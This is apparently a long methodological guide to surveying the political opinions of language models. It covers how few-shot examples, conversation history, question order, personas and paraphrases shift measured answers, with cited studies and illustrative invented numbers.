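Long sets can become expensive because the model has to process all the examples again for every target question. Take an illustrative study with sixty example turns of 40 tokens each. It has 1,222 pairs of a respondent and a target question, and it asks each target question in 50 paraphrases. The number of prompts is

$$1{,}222 \times 50 = 61{,}100$$

and the number of input tokens for the examples alone is

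$$61{,}100 \times 60 \times 40 = 146{,}640{,}000$$

or about 147 million. With four examples instead of sixty, it would be just under 10 million.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The software stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. In this study, the 50 paraphrases for a pair can share the same sixty examples if the target question comes last. The model then processes the examples only once per pair, for a total of 2.9 million tokens, and reuses the stored calculations for the other 143.7 million. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price (again an illustrative figure), the examples cost as much as 17.3 million ordinary tokens, a saving of about 88%. Some providers charge extra to store a prompt, and they delete stored prompts after a while, so the 50 paraphrases should run close together.

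Shuffling the examples reduces the saving from caching, because each new order changes the beginning of the prompt. If the researcher uses ten orders per pair with five paraphrases each, the model has to process 29.3 million tokens from scratch and can reuse 117.3 million. The cost rises to the equivalent of 41.1 million ordinary tokens. That is still less than a third of the cost without caching, so cost is a weak reason to use only one order.

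Caching only avoids processing the same input again. The examples still take up room in the context window and affect the answer just as much as they would without caching.

### Choosing the number

Since the best number depends on the model and the questions, the researcher has to find it by testing. A sensible approach is to start with no examples, raise the number in steps such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and plot two things separately. One is format compliance, the share of replies that fit the answer format. The other is the answer shift, the average change in the probability of "yes" compared with the default answer. For $Q$ target questions and $n$ examples, it is

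$$S(n) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \left| p_n(q) - p_0(q) \right|$$

where $p_n(q)$ is the probability of "yes" on question $q$ after $n$ examples. The absolute value prevents a shift towards "yes" on one question from cancelling a shift towards "no" on another. Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers.

| Examples | Replies in the right format | Answer shift, in percentage points |
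|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 7 |
| 2 | 96% | 4 |
| 4 | 99% | 5 |
| 8 | 99% | 11 |
| 16 | 99% | 19 |
| 32 | 99% | 24 |

In this case, four examples are enough for the model to learn the format, and any more only strengthen the persona. A researcher measuring the default answer would use at most four, and would report the 5-point shift or try to reduce it with non-political examples. A researcher predicting real respondents would want the persona, and should add a third curve showing how well the model predicts answers it hasn't seen. The right number of examples is roughly where that curve levels off.

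Some details of the test can easily distort the curves:

- At each step, the researcher should add to the existing examples instead of drawing a new set, so that the number isn't confused with the choice. Putting the new ones at the front keeps the last example the same.
- Every step needs several sets and several orders, because a single sequence can be erratic.
- Repeating the test without examples shows how much the answers vary by chance. If two such runs differ by 3 points, a shift of 4 means little.
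- If examples turn refusals into "yes" or "no", the researcher should count that change separately instead of dropping the questions.

It also makes sense to test a few steps beyond the number of examples the study will use, because the crossover formula implies that a small shift at four examples doesn't guarantee a small shift at eight.

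## When the earlier answers are the model's own

If a chat model answers a sixty-item questionnaire in one conversation, every reply stays in the text, so the last item comes after 59 answered questions. Those replies can influence the next answer just as examples written by the researcher do. Asking each item in a new conversation avoids this.

When a model answers several questions in one conversation, a chance answer to the first can influence the rest. As an invented example, suppose a model has no settled view on rent control, the minimum wage or a wealth tax, and gives the left-wing answer half the time when each question comes in a fresh conversation. When all three come in the same conversation, it gives another left-wing answer with probability 0.8 after one and 0.9 after two. Right-wing answers have an equally strong effect in the other direction. The probability of three left-wing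 answers is then $0.5\times0.8\times0.9=0.36$.

| Answers to the three questions | Three fresh conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All left-wing | 12.5% | 36% |
| All right-wing | 12.5% | 36% |
| Mixed | 75% | 28% |

Over many conversations, half of the answers are left-wing in both designs, so the average doesn't distinguish them. But a researcher who runs only one conversation has a 72% chance of seeing three answers in the same direction, and that direction depends mostly on the first answer, which is equally likely to go either way.

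Repeating the conversation may not expose the problem. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, to 0. The conversation then comes out much the same every time, so the first answer looks stable even though the model might sometimes give the opposite answer at a higher temperature.

Newer models can also be influenced in this way. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared ratings that GPT-5 and three other OpenAI models gave one at a time with ratings they gave together. The two sets differed significantly on many of the criteria. The models were annotating text, though, so the effect on opinions could be much larger or smaller.

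### What a shared history does to a personality test

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with a personality questionnaire. Seven models rated 120 statements, such as "You worry about things", on a five-point scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". In one condition, each statement came in a fresh conversation, while in the other, the conversation included all the earlier statements and replies.

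To measure consistency, the researchers ran the test three times with a small change between runs, such as reordering the options, and counted the statements that got the same score all three times. They tried five kinds of change on each model, for a total of 35 comparisons. Keeping the history raised agreement in 26 of them and lowered it in eight. The table shows some of the larger effects.

| Model | What changed between runs | Same score, fresh conversations | Same score, one conversation |
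|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wording of the options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Order of the options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Instruction | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instruction | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature | 40.0% | 24.2% |

The higher agreement figures could reflect a stable personality that the conversation brings out, or only similar early replies. All three runs presented the statements in the same order. If the first few replies match, each run gives the model nearly the same examples to follow, and the later replies will tend to match too.

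Two further tests by Sandhan and colleagues favour the second reading. In the first, they let GPT-3.5 Turbo see only its most recent answers and gradually increased how many it saw. As the number grew, its replies approached those it gave with the full history, as one would expect if the old answers were working as few-shot examples. In the second, they compared replies to pairs of statements. Models were consistent on pairs that mean much the same, such as taking charge and trying to lead others, but struggled with pairs that call for opposite replies, such as distrusting people and trusting what they say. A model that tends to repeat its earlier answers would show this pattern.

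The history also changed the personality that the test measured, most of all in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. To find out which profile was better, the researchers had these two models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had already scored. With the history, the average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4 Turbo, while random answers had an error of 8.21. The improvement is small and was measured on assigned characters. There are no human scores for a model's default personality, so the test can't show which of the two default profiles is right.

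All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none reasons before replying. When Sandhan and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, conversation history lowered agreement between runs from 64.2% to 14.2% instead of raising it. They attribute this to the model sometimes trying to match its earlier answers and sometimes looking for a pattern that the user might expect. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so a researcher can't assume that a long conversation will make them more consistent.

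### What happens when the questions change places

If earlier answers shape later ones, changing the order of the questions should change the result. Sandhan and colleagues presented the same statements in random order, grouped by personality trait, or rotating through the traits. The profiles of the two GPT models hardly changed, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed a lot, especially when the statements were grouped by trait.

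Another of their experiments suggests why. The models chose option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", only two or three times in 120. The researchers then falsified the history so that every earlier reply was C. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to C completely. The GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, so most of their replies still depended on something other than the planted answers. A model that relies almost entirely on its history will be sensitive to whatever comes first in it.

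A model's earlier answers can affect its later ones even when reordering the questions changes little. The GPT models kept similar profiles in all three orders, but those profiles were far from the ones they produced in fresh conversations. Reordering the questions is a useful check, but measuring how far the answers have moved from the default requires a comparison with fresh conversations.

People are sensitive to question order too. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed the same question about Al Gore. Gore's rating was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. Survey researchers have found in 72 datasets that, even when question order shifts the answers, the share of people who say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other is nearly the same in both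 orders. In the Gallup poll it was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

This regularity is the QQ (quantum question) equality, which comes from a theory of human judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested whether a chat model satisfies it. If $M_{AB}$ is the probability that the two answers differ when question A comes first, and $M_{BA}$ the probability when B comes first, the equality is

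$$M_{AB} - M_{BA} = 0$$

A model could satisfy this equality without resembling people, because, as Kang proves, simple repetition is enough. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer half the time and otherwise answers the second question as if it stood alone. In the Gallup data, the ratings were 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore when each was asked about first. Independent answers would differ in $0.50\times0.32+0.50\times0.68=50\%$ of cases, and repetition halves this to 25%, whichever question comes first. The equality therefore holds exactly, even though Clinton's rating rises to 59% in second place and Gore's falls to 59%. Human survey data have ruled out this kind of repetition as an explanation for people's answers, but it remains a possible explanation for those of language models.

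Kang tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 18 pairs of questions. For each pair, Kang wrote each possible first answer into the conversation as an assistant turn, then read the probability of each answer to the second question. The model's answers violated the equality on 13 of the 18 pairs.

These verdicts mean little, because on 17 of the 18 pairs the model put more than 99% of its probability on one answer at most of the points Kang measured. Asking it to answer as a survey respondent left 7 of 8 pairs saturated in this way. In 13 of the pairs, the answer options were labeled A and B, and swapping the letters changed the verdict on four of them.

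On one of the pairs that satisfied the equality, the model always said "no" to both questions in one order. In the other order, it said "yes" to both 39% of the time, averaged over the two ways of assigning the letters. Its two answers matched every time in both orders, so the equality held even though the order changed the answers to both questions.

Kang therefore recommends checking how spread out the probabilities are before treating them as a distribution of opinion. In a saturated model, a probability of 99% may become 1% when the order of the questions changes, so it does not necessarily reflect a firm view. The evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, so it shows that this problem can occur but not how often.

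### Copying, consistency or a guess about the speaker

At least three explanations could account for why earlier answers influence later ones. The model may copy a reply from earlier in the text. It may favour answers that fit a position it has already taken. Or, on the Bayesian account, it may treat the earlier answers as evidence about who is speaking and continue as that speaker.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether it matters whose answer the model sees. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B and asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second message, they gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. The advice supported the first answer, contradicted it or was neutral. The researchers left the first answer visible in half of the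 conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was neutral, Gemma never changed it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

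They then kept the conversation the same but told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Simple copying can't easily explain this, and another control makes that explanation even less likely. The researchers gave Gemma an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and put the wrong answer in its earlier turn. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the earlier answer was its own correct one, so its answers still depended on the question. The answer a model seems to have given earlier may influence it more on a political question, where there is no correct answer to counter it.

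Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. Their results fit an inference about the speaker equally well, since another model's answer is poor evidence of what this speaker will say. Asking the same question twice can't separate the two explanations, but a questionnaire could:

- After a "no" to higher rents, a copying model would also say "no" to lower rents.
- A model that only wants to be consistent would say "yes" to lower rents, but its answers on unrelated subjects would stay the same.
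- A model that has inferred a left-wing speaker would also move to the left on subjects such as immigration.

The explanation probably differs between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B picked option C for every statement after the planted answers, so they seem much more likely than Gemma to be copying.

Work on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also points to imitation. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) had three models play games, navigate mazes and shop online. They describe conversational inertia, in which an agent treats its own past replies as examples and keeps acting the same way even when it should do something new. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. As the conversation grew, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention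 to the user's messages stayed about the same. Each new token attended especially strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, as expected if the model were using those replies as a template.

The effect of deleting old turns is more convincing evidence that imitation caused the failures than attention patterns alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 over eight tasks with its whole history, 64.9 with only the last six rounds, and 68.9 when the researchers periodically cleared all but the last round. GPT-4o mini improved from 64.6 with the whole history to 71.1 with periodic clearing. Clearing also shortens the prompt, so part of the gain may be unrelated to imitation.

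The attribution result also matters for whether researchers should supply their own examples as chat turns or as a block of text. If opinions behave like Gemma's answers about latitude, a block labelled as another person's answers should show the model the format while influencing its opinions less than chat turns would. This needs testing before researchers rely on it, because Kumaran and colleagues used factual questions and showed the model an answer to the same question.

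### How a conversation can change stated beliefs

Earlier questionnaire answers are only one kind of context. In ordinary use, a model may have spent an hour reading documents or arguing a case before someone asks for its opinion. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) found that even an unrelated opening paragraph can shift a small model's Political Compass scores.

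Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how longer activities affect a model's stated position in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task and then asked again. For moral dilemmas and safety questions, the task was either a debate, in which two models argued opposite sides, or persuasion, in which one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds of conversation. For political questions, such as gun control and abortion, the model either read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure or researched the subject on the web. The table shows how often each model's stated position changed.

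| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The researchers deliberately chose debate and persuasion examples on which different models tend to disagree, so those figures are not typical of all questions. The reading figures are more relevant to opinion surveys. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to the same political questions after web research, so variation can hardly explain the 13.5% that changed after reading.

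Reading a text generally moved the models' answers towards its politics. Conservative works had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had further to move. With conservative works, the shift also grew as the models read more.

To test whether particular passages caused the changes in position, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Across three conservative works and ten questions, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases when it read the full text, and in 83% to 90% when up to 200 relevant sentences were removed. The researchers concluded that a text's general framing mattered more than its specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its position in 77% to 90% of cases when it read only the relevant sentences, which suggests that either the framing or the specific information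 may be enough.

The opinion a model gives at the end of a long working session may therefore differ from its default answer, even if nobody has tried to persuade it. Someone studying how a model influences its users might want to measure this later opinion. Measuring the default answer requires giving the questionnaire before the reading or in a separate conversation.

### When an assigned persona fades

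When a model has been assigned a persona, a long conversation can pull it back toward its default answers, the opposite of the effect described so far. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, told seven models to play fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds with them. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut off copies of each conversation at ten different points and added test questions there, so that they could compare answers to the same question early and late.

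The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, but more in the ones about ordinary tasks. On a personality test, the answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the character from the plain model had fallen by about 41%. Larger models kept more of the persona, but not all of it. None of the conversations came close to filling the model's context window.

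Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona's description, which appears only once, at the start, is diluted as the conversation grows. The model may also be imitating its own earlier replies. A reply with a shortbread recipe reads much like the usual assistant's, and after dozens of such replies the conversation contains far more examples of the assistant than of Lestat. Imitation would explain why the persona fades faster in task conversations, but not why it also faded in interviews, where most replies were in character, so dilution probably matters too.

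When a model plays a survey respondent, its later answers may increasingly reflect the default assistant's opinions instead of the persona's. If the default leans left, a conservative persona would seem to become more moderate during the interview. A researcher can check for this by moving some questions from the end to the beginning.

Giving the persona again in a fresh conversation for every run avoids the problem, and a detailed persona can still produce consistent answers. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models answer a clinical questionnaire as assigned patients in 50 separate conversations. For five of the models, the overall scores typically varied by 2% to 4% of their average.

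### When one conversation is the right design

Agreement among answers from one conversation is weak evidence that the model held a view beforehand. In the three-question example, suppose a model with a firm political view gives three answers in the same direction 90% of the time, whether the questions are asked in one conversation or in separate ones. In separate conversations, a model without a view does so 25% of the time, so three matching answers are 3.6 times as likely from the model with a view. In one conversation, the model without a view does so 72% of the time, so the ratio drops to 1.25 and three matching answers are almost no evidence of a prior view.

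A single conversation can still be better for predicting a real person's answers. *SCBO* (2026) argues for putting related survey questions in the same prompt, because a person's answers to them are correlated and asking each one separately loses that information. Grouping the questions also means the model processes the respondent's details only once per group. The influence of one answer on the next is useful here, and the researcher can compare the predictions with what people said. A wrong early prediction can still cause errors in later ones, so it helps to try several question orders.

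Asking the questions in one conversation also makes sense when the study is about the conversation itself. A study of what models tell users after an hour of discussion has to include that discussion, and a study of whether models show human order effects has to ask the questions one after another. The result then describes the model together with a particular history, and the researcher should report both.

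A researcher can measure how much the conversation history affects the answers by asking the same questions in the same order with and without it. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) did this in 200 therapy-style and biographical interviews, keeping the full conversation in some sessions and starting a new one for each question in others. An opinion study could use the same design and count how many answers change. It would report the answers from the new conversations as the model's defaults.

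## A full run with sixty examples, and the controls it needs

Questionnaire Modeling combines many of these choices in one experiment. Each prompt contains sixty answers from one real person, laid out as chat turns, and Haller and colleagues average the model's predictions over many people. They took the answers from Smartvote, a Swiss website where candidates fill in a questionnaire so that voters can compare them. Of the 200 politicians who won seats in the 2023 National Council election, 192 had filled it in. The researchers left out losing candidates, assuming the winners better represent Swiss voters.

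The example turns were sixty policy questions on subjects from legalising cannabis to lowering the voting age, and they always appeared in the questionnaire's original order. The target questions were seven statements about broader values. One was that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures, and the others concerned free markets, redistribution, stay-at-home parents, digitalisation, punishing criminals and protecting the environment.

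The politicians had answered on scales, and the researchers reduced these answers to "yes" and "no". They counted "rather yes" as "yes" and dropped neutral answers to the value statements, which left 1,222 of the 1,344 possible pairs of a politician and a statement. For each pair, they gave the model the politician's sixty answers followed by the statement, then read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The models were Llama 3.1 in three sizes, OLMo 7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2024 or earlier.

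### Scoring one statement

As with the answer letters in OpinionQA, the researchers first rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to 1. For politician $i$, this gives

$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i(\text{yes})}{p_i(\text{yes})+p_i(\text{no})}$$

Personalization accuracy is the share of politicians for whom the likelier reply matches the actual one. The bias score compares averages instead. With $a_i$ equal to 1 if the politician said "yes" and 0 otherwise, it is

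$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

Here is an invented sample of five politicians.

| Politician | Actual answer | Model's probability of "yes" | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| C | Yes | 0.40 | No |
| D | No | 0.30 | No |
| E | No | 0.20 | No |

The model is right about four of the five, so its accuracy is 80%. Its average probability of "yes" is 0.50, while the share of politicians who said "yes" is 0.60, so its bias is −0.10, or −10 points. A negative score means the model underestimates agreement with the statement. Whether that counts as left-wing or right-wing depends on the statement.

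A model can score well on bias and badly on accuracy. If it gave all five politicians a 0.60 probability of answering "yes", its bias would be zero, but it would predict "yes" for everyone and be right only 60% of the time. Haller and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the politicians split evenly and the model gives a probability of 0.51 to the wrong answer for each of them, so its bias and accuracy are both zero.

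### Why a better predictor looks less biased

The table shows the averages for the instruction-tuned models over the seven statements. The last column is the average absolute value of the bias, so a positive score on one statement can't cancel a negative score on another.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average size of bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.9% | 9.4 |
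| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 30.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.1% | 46.0 |

Always predicting the more common answer would be right 61.6% of the time, so Llama 8B and GPT-3.5 barely beat it and OLMo does far worse.

The larger Llama models have less bias by this measure, but this may only mean that they predict better. A model that predicted every politician correctly and with full confidence would have a bias of zero, whatever it would answer by default. Across all models and statements, the correlation between accuracy and the size of the bias was −0.63. Taken separately, only three of the seven statements showed a statistically significant correlation, so the bias score does contain some information beyond accuracy.

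When a model predicts poorly, its preference for one reply can look like a political view. About 70.1% of the politicians disagreed that a child does best with a parent at home full-time. Llama 8B, Llama 70B and GPT-3.5 each had an accuracy of 70.1%, which is what a model would get by predicting "no" for everyone. Their biases of −26.5 to −28.9 were close to the lowest possible score, −29.9. Someone who saw only the bias might conclude that these models have progressive views on parenting, when they may just have failed to identify the politicians who agreed. Llama 405B identified most of them, with an accuracy of 90.2% and a bias of 2.2.

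Haller and colleagues also placed the scores on a scale from liberal to conservative. Only GPT-3.5 leaned mostly one way, towards liberal answers. The researchers speculate that OpenAI tuned it not to adopt opinions from the prompt too readily, which would also explain its low accuracy.

The method works on base models, which rarely answer "yes" or "no" without examples, so a researcher can compare a model before and after instruction tuning. On the parenting statement, tuning moved Llama 70B's bias from 21.0 to −26.5.

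### How much of the stability comes from real answers

To see whether wording still mattered, Haller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 50 paraphrases of each statement and calculated the bias for each one. They used only a tenth of the politicians for this, about 17 per statement. They call the spread of the 50 scores bias variability, and the paper prints its formula as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Bias}_k^2}$$

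This formula is missing a step. A standard deviation requires subtracting the average bias first:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\text{Bias}_k-\overline{\text{Bias}}\right)^2}$$

If a model had a bias of −20 on every paraphrase, the printed formula would give a variability of 20, while the correct one would give 0. The researchers probably calculated it correctly and left the step out only in print, since the printed formula could hardly produce the variability of 0.0 reported for OLMo's base version on digitalisation, where its bias was −94.5. Replications should use the correct formula.

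The researchers compared three conditions: no examples, sixty questions with the politicians' real answers, and the same sixty questions with random "yes" or "no" answers. The table gives the variability in points for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers | Share of the improvement from random answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 96% |
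| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 | All of it |

For Llama 8B, real answers lowered the variability by 7.1 points and random ones by 6.8, which is 96% as much. Almost all of its extra stability therefore came from having examples at all, just as random labels still help a model classify film reviews. Real answers made a further difference only in the two larger Llama models. Those models were also much better at predicting what each politician would say, so part of their stability comes from simulating the politician and isn't good evidence that the models have stable views of their own.

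Variability differed greatly between statements, which the averages don't show. On punishing criminals, Llama 405B's variability was 1.0 without examples, 16.3 with random answers and 4.6 with real ones, so examples made a very stable answer less stable. On digitalisation, it was 46.9 without examples and still 38.4 with real answers. The highest possible standard deviation here is 50, so even after sixty examples the reply must have varied between mostly "yes" and mostly "no" depending on the paraphrase.

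Some details of the design make small differences hard to interpret. The prompt without examples ended with "Your response:", which the other prompts lacked, so the first two columns differ in more than the examples. With about 17 politicians per statement, the gap between 21.5 and 21.7 for GPT-3.5 is too small to be meaningful. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning slightly, for instance by replacing "fear" with being "anxious", and a model might reasonably answer differently as a result.

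### Stable scores that still depend on the examples

Random and real answers gave similar stability but often quite different bias scores. The sign of the score changed for the base Llama 70B on the environment and for the tuned Llama 405B on free markets. In those two cases, a researcher who chose between the two kinds of examples by stability alone could report a bias in either direction.

The order of the examples mattered too. Haller and colleagues tried six new orders, three of which kept the same final example, and also removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the examples. In both tests, the last example strongly influenced the answer. In the original order, the last question is always whether Switzerland should return to strict neutrality, so a politician's view on neutrality may have counted for more than their views on most of the other 59 questions, even when the target question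 was about parenting. Removing examples seemed to change the bias more than reordering them did, but a shorter prompt also contains different examples, so the test can't show whether the change came from the prompt's length or from the choice of examples.

The paper also contradicts itself about the security statement. Haller and colleagues write in the discussion that the tuned Llama 70B and 405B are both strongly biased against it, but their results give −19.8 for the 405B model and 0.0 for the 70B model.

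Even if 0.0 is correct, it applies only to the original wording. Across the paraphrases, the 70B model's bias on this statement had a standard deviation of 29.2 points. The paper gives the 0.0 a standard error of 3.7 points, but that covers only the uncertainty from the choice of politicians. Averaging over all 50 paraphrases would be much safer, because it would reduce the uncertainty due to wording to $29.2/\sqrt{50}$, or about 4.1 points.

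### Arms that separate the causes

An arm is one version of the prompt in an experiment. Haller and colleagues used three main arms, enough to show that examples stabilise the answers. Finding out why an answer changes takes more arms, and each should differ from another in only one respect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does this by using plain survey questions as a control and separately testing politically loaded terms, loaded premises and a biography of the user. The following arms cover the main possibilities for example turns.

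| Arm | What the researcher changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Asks the target question alone, with the same instruction | The default answer, as the point of comparison |
| Random answers | Keeps the example questions but fills in "yes" or "no" at random, in several draws | The effect of having examples at all |
| Opposed personas | Uses one set of consistently left-wing answers and one of consistently right-wing answers | How far the speaker's politics moves the answer |
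| Reversed answers | Turns every "yes" in a set into "no" and the reverse | Whether the model uses the example answers |
| Shuffled order | Rearranges the same example turns | The influence of position, especially the last one |
| Paraphrases | Rewords the target question | Sensitivity to wording |
| Reversed options | Asks for "no" or "yes" instead of "yes" or "no" | Preference for the option that comes first |

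The reversed-answers arm changes both the speaker's politics and the balance of "yes" and "no" replies. If a respondent said "yes" forty times and "no" twenty times, the reversed set has a majority of "no". The model might then say "yes" less often because of the new politics or because of the new majority. To tell these apart, the researcher can also reverse the wording of each example question along with its answer. A "yes" to legalising cannabis becomes a "no" to keeping it illegal, so the speaker's views stay the same but the replies are opposite. If the model's answer to the target question still changes, the model is probably copying the replies.

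Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Political Plasticity*, which measured how far apart left-wing and right-wing examples would move a model's answers to 200 yes/no questions about economic and personal freedom. In the first version of their examples, one side's answers were all "yes", so they wrote an opposite version of each question and picked between the two at random. With four such examples in the user's message, answers moved substantially, mainly on economic questions, and they moved further as the number of examples rose from one to nine. Telling the model in the system prompt to take a left or right position had little effect on most models.

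They then reversed the 200 target questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer. A model that followed the politics of the examples should have reversed its replies as well. In most of the models, the political shift instead went in the wrong direction and was larger than before. Only Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano behaved as expected. The researchers suspect that the other models had seen similar questionnaires in training, or that they avoided taking a liberal position when a question directly called for one. The examples may also have made those models favour a particular word rather than a political position. Using only the original questions would have given misleading results.

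In a final experiment with nine examples and questions worded both ways, the GPT-5 models again adapted to the examples in all six languages tested. Llama 3.3 70B's answers hardly changed in English, which is surprising because the slightly older Llama 3.1 70B clearly used the Swiss politicians' answers. The layout may partly explain this, since Bianchi and colleagues put all the examples in one user message instead of separate chat turns, but the number of examples also differed greatly.

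### Rewording, reversing and reordering the target question

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives another reason to reverse the target question. Braun asked five models about legal texts and compared a choice between two options with a yes/no version of the same question. In English, the yes/no version made all five models choose the second option, now "no", 31% to 203% more often. Braun also asked whether the model disagreed, so that "no" stood for the first option, and concluded that models favour the word "no" whichever option it stands for.

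The counts don't fit that conclusion very well. With two neutral options, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first one 2,915 times out of 3,394. A consistent model would have said "no" 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed, and a preference for "no" would have raised that number. Llama said "no" only 1,390 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. They may have tended to reject whichever option the question named, or the double negative may have confused them. Opinion researchers can avoid the same mistake by comparing reversed answers with what the original answers imply.

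A short calculation does this. Let $p$ be the probability of "yes" to the original question and $r$ the probability of "yes" to its opposite. If a preference for one word adds the same amount to both, then

$$\text{support} = \frac{p+(1-r)}{2}, \qquad \text{lean towards "yes"} = \frac{p+r-1}{2}$$

With $p=0.70$ and $r=0.50$, support is 0.60 and the lean towards "yes" is 0.10. The original question alone would have overstated the model's support by ten percentage points. This calculation only works if the second question is the opposite of the first. Asking about higher spending and then lower spending would not work, because a person can reasonably reject both.

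Paraphrases and reordered options test different weaknesses, so one can't replace the other. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gave its most common answer across variants of the same question. On opinion and value questions, the figure was 0.888 across rewordings of the instruction but only 0.328 across reorderings of the options. Both were higher on factual questions, at 0.938 and 0.485.

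Reordering isn't always the more harmful change, however. In *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), 8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers stayed the same with reversed options and 16% with paraphrases, but for Gemini 1.5 Pro the shares were 69% and 55%. The paper's free tool, also called QSTN, generates these variants automatically and can also shuffle the questions or ask each in a fresh conversation.

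Paraphrases may also push all the answers in the same direction, so their effects may not cancel out over a whole questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the official Political Compass with a reworded version. Answers to individual items stayed strongly correlated between the two, but rewording raised the English economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

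### Reading the arms together

Suppose the target question is whether the state should reduce differences in income, where "yes" is the left-wing answer. The results below are invented, and each is an average over many runs.

| Arm | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.55 |
| Left-leaning examples | 0.85 |
| Right-leaning examples | 0.25 |

Random answers lower the probability by 0.15 compared with no examples. This is the effect of putting answered political questions before the target when the answers have no consistent politics. The drop might occur because the model now follows the format, or because random answers suggest a speaker without firm views.

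Another arm, with non-political examples, can help separate these explanations. Bianchi and colleagues used such examples in their system-prompt experiments, with random answers to questions like whether people should take off their shoes indoors. If examples of this kind gave 0.68 here, the format would explain only 0.02 of the drop, and the political content would explain the other 0.13.

Compared with random answers, the left-leaning examples raise the probability by 0.30 and the right-leaning ones lower it by 0.30, so consistent political answers have an equally strong effect in both directions. If the researcher had compared both sets only with the no-example arm, the right-leaning examples would have seemed three times as powerful, with a change of 0.45 against 0.15. This difference arises because random answers alone lower the probability by 0.15.

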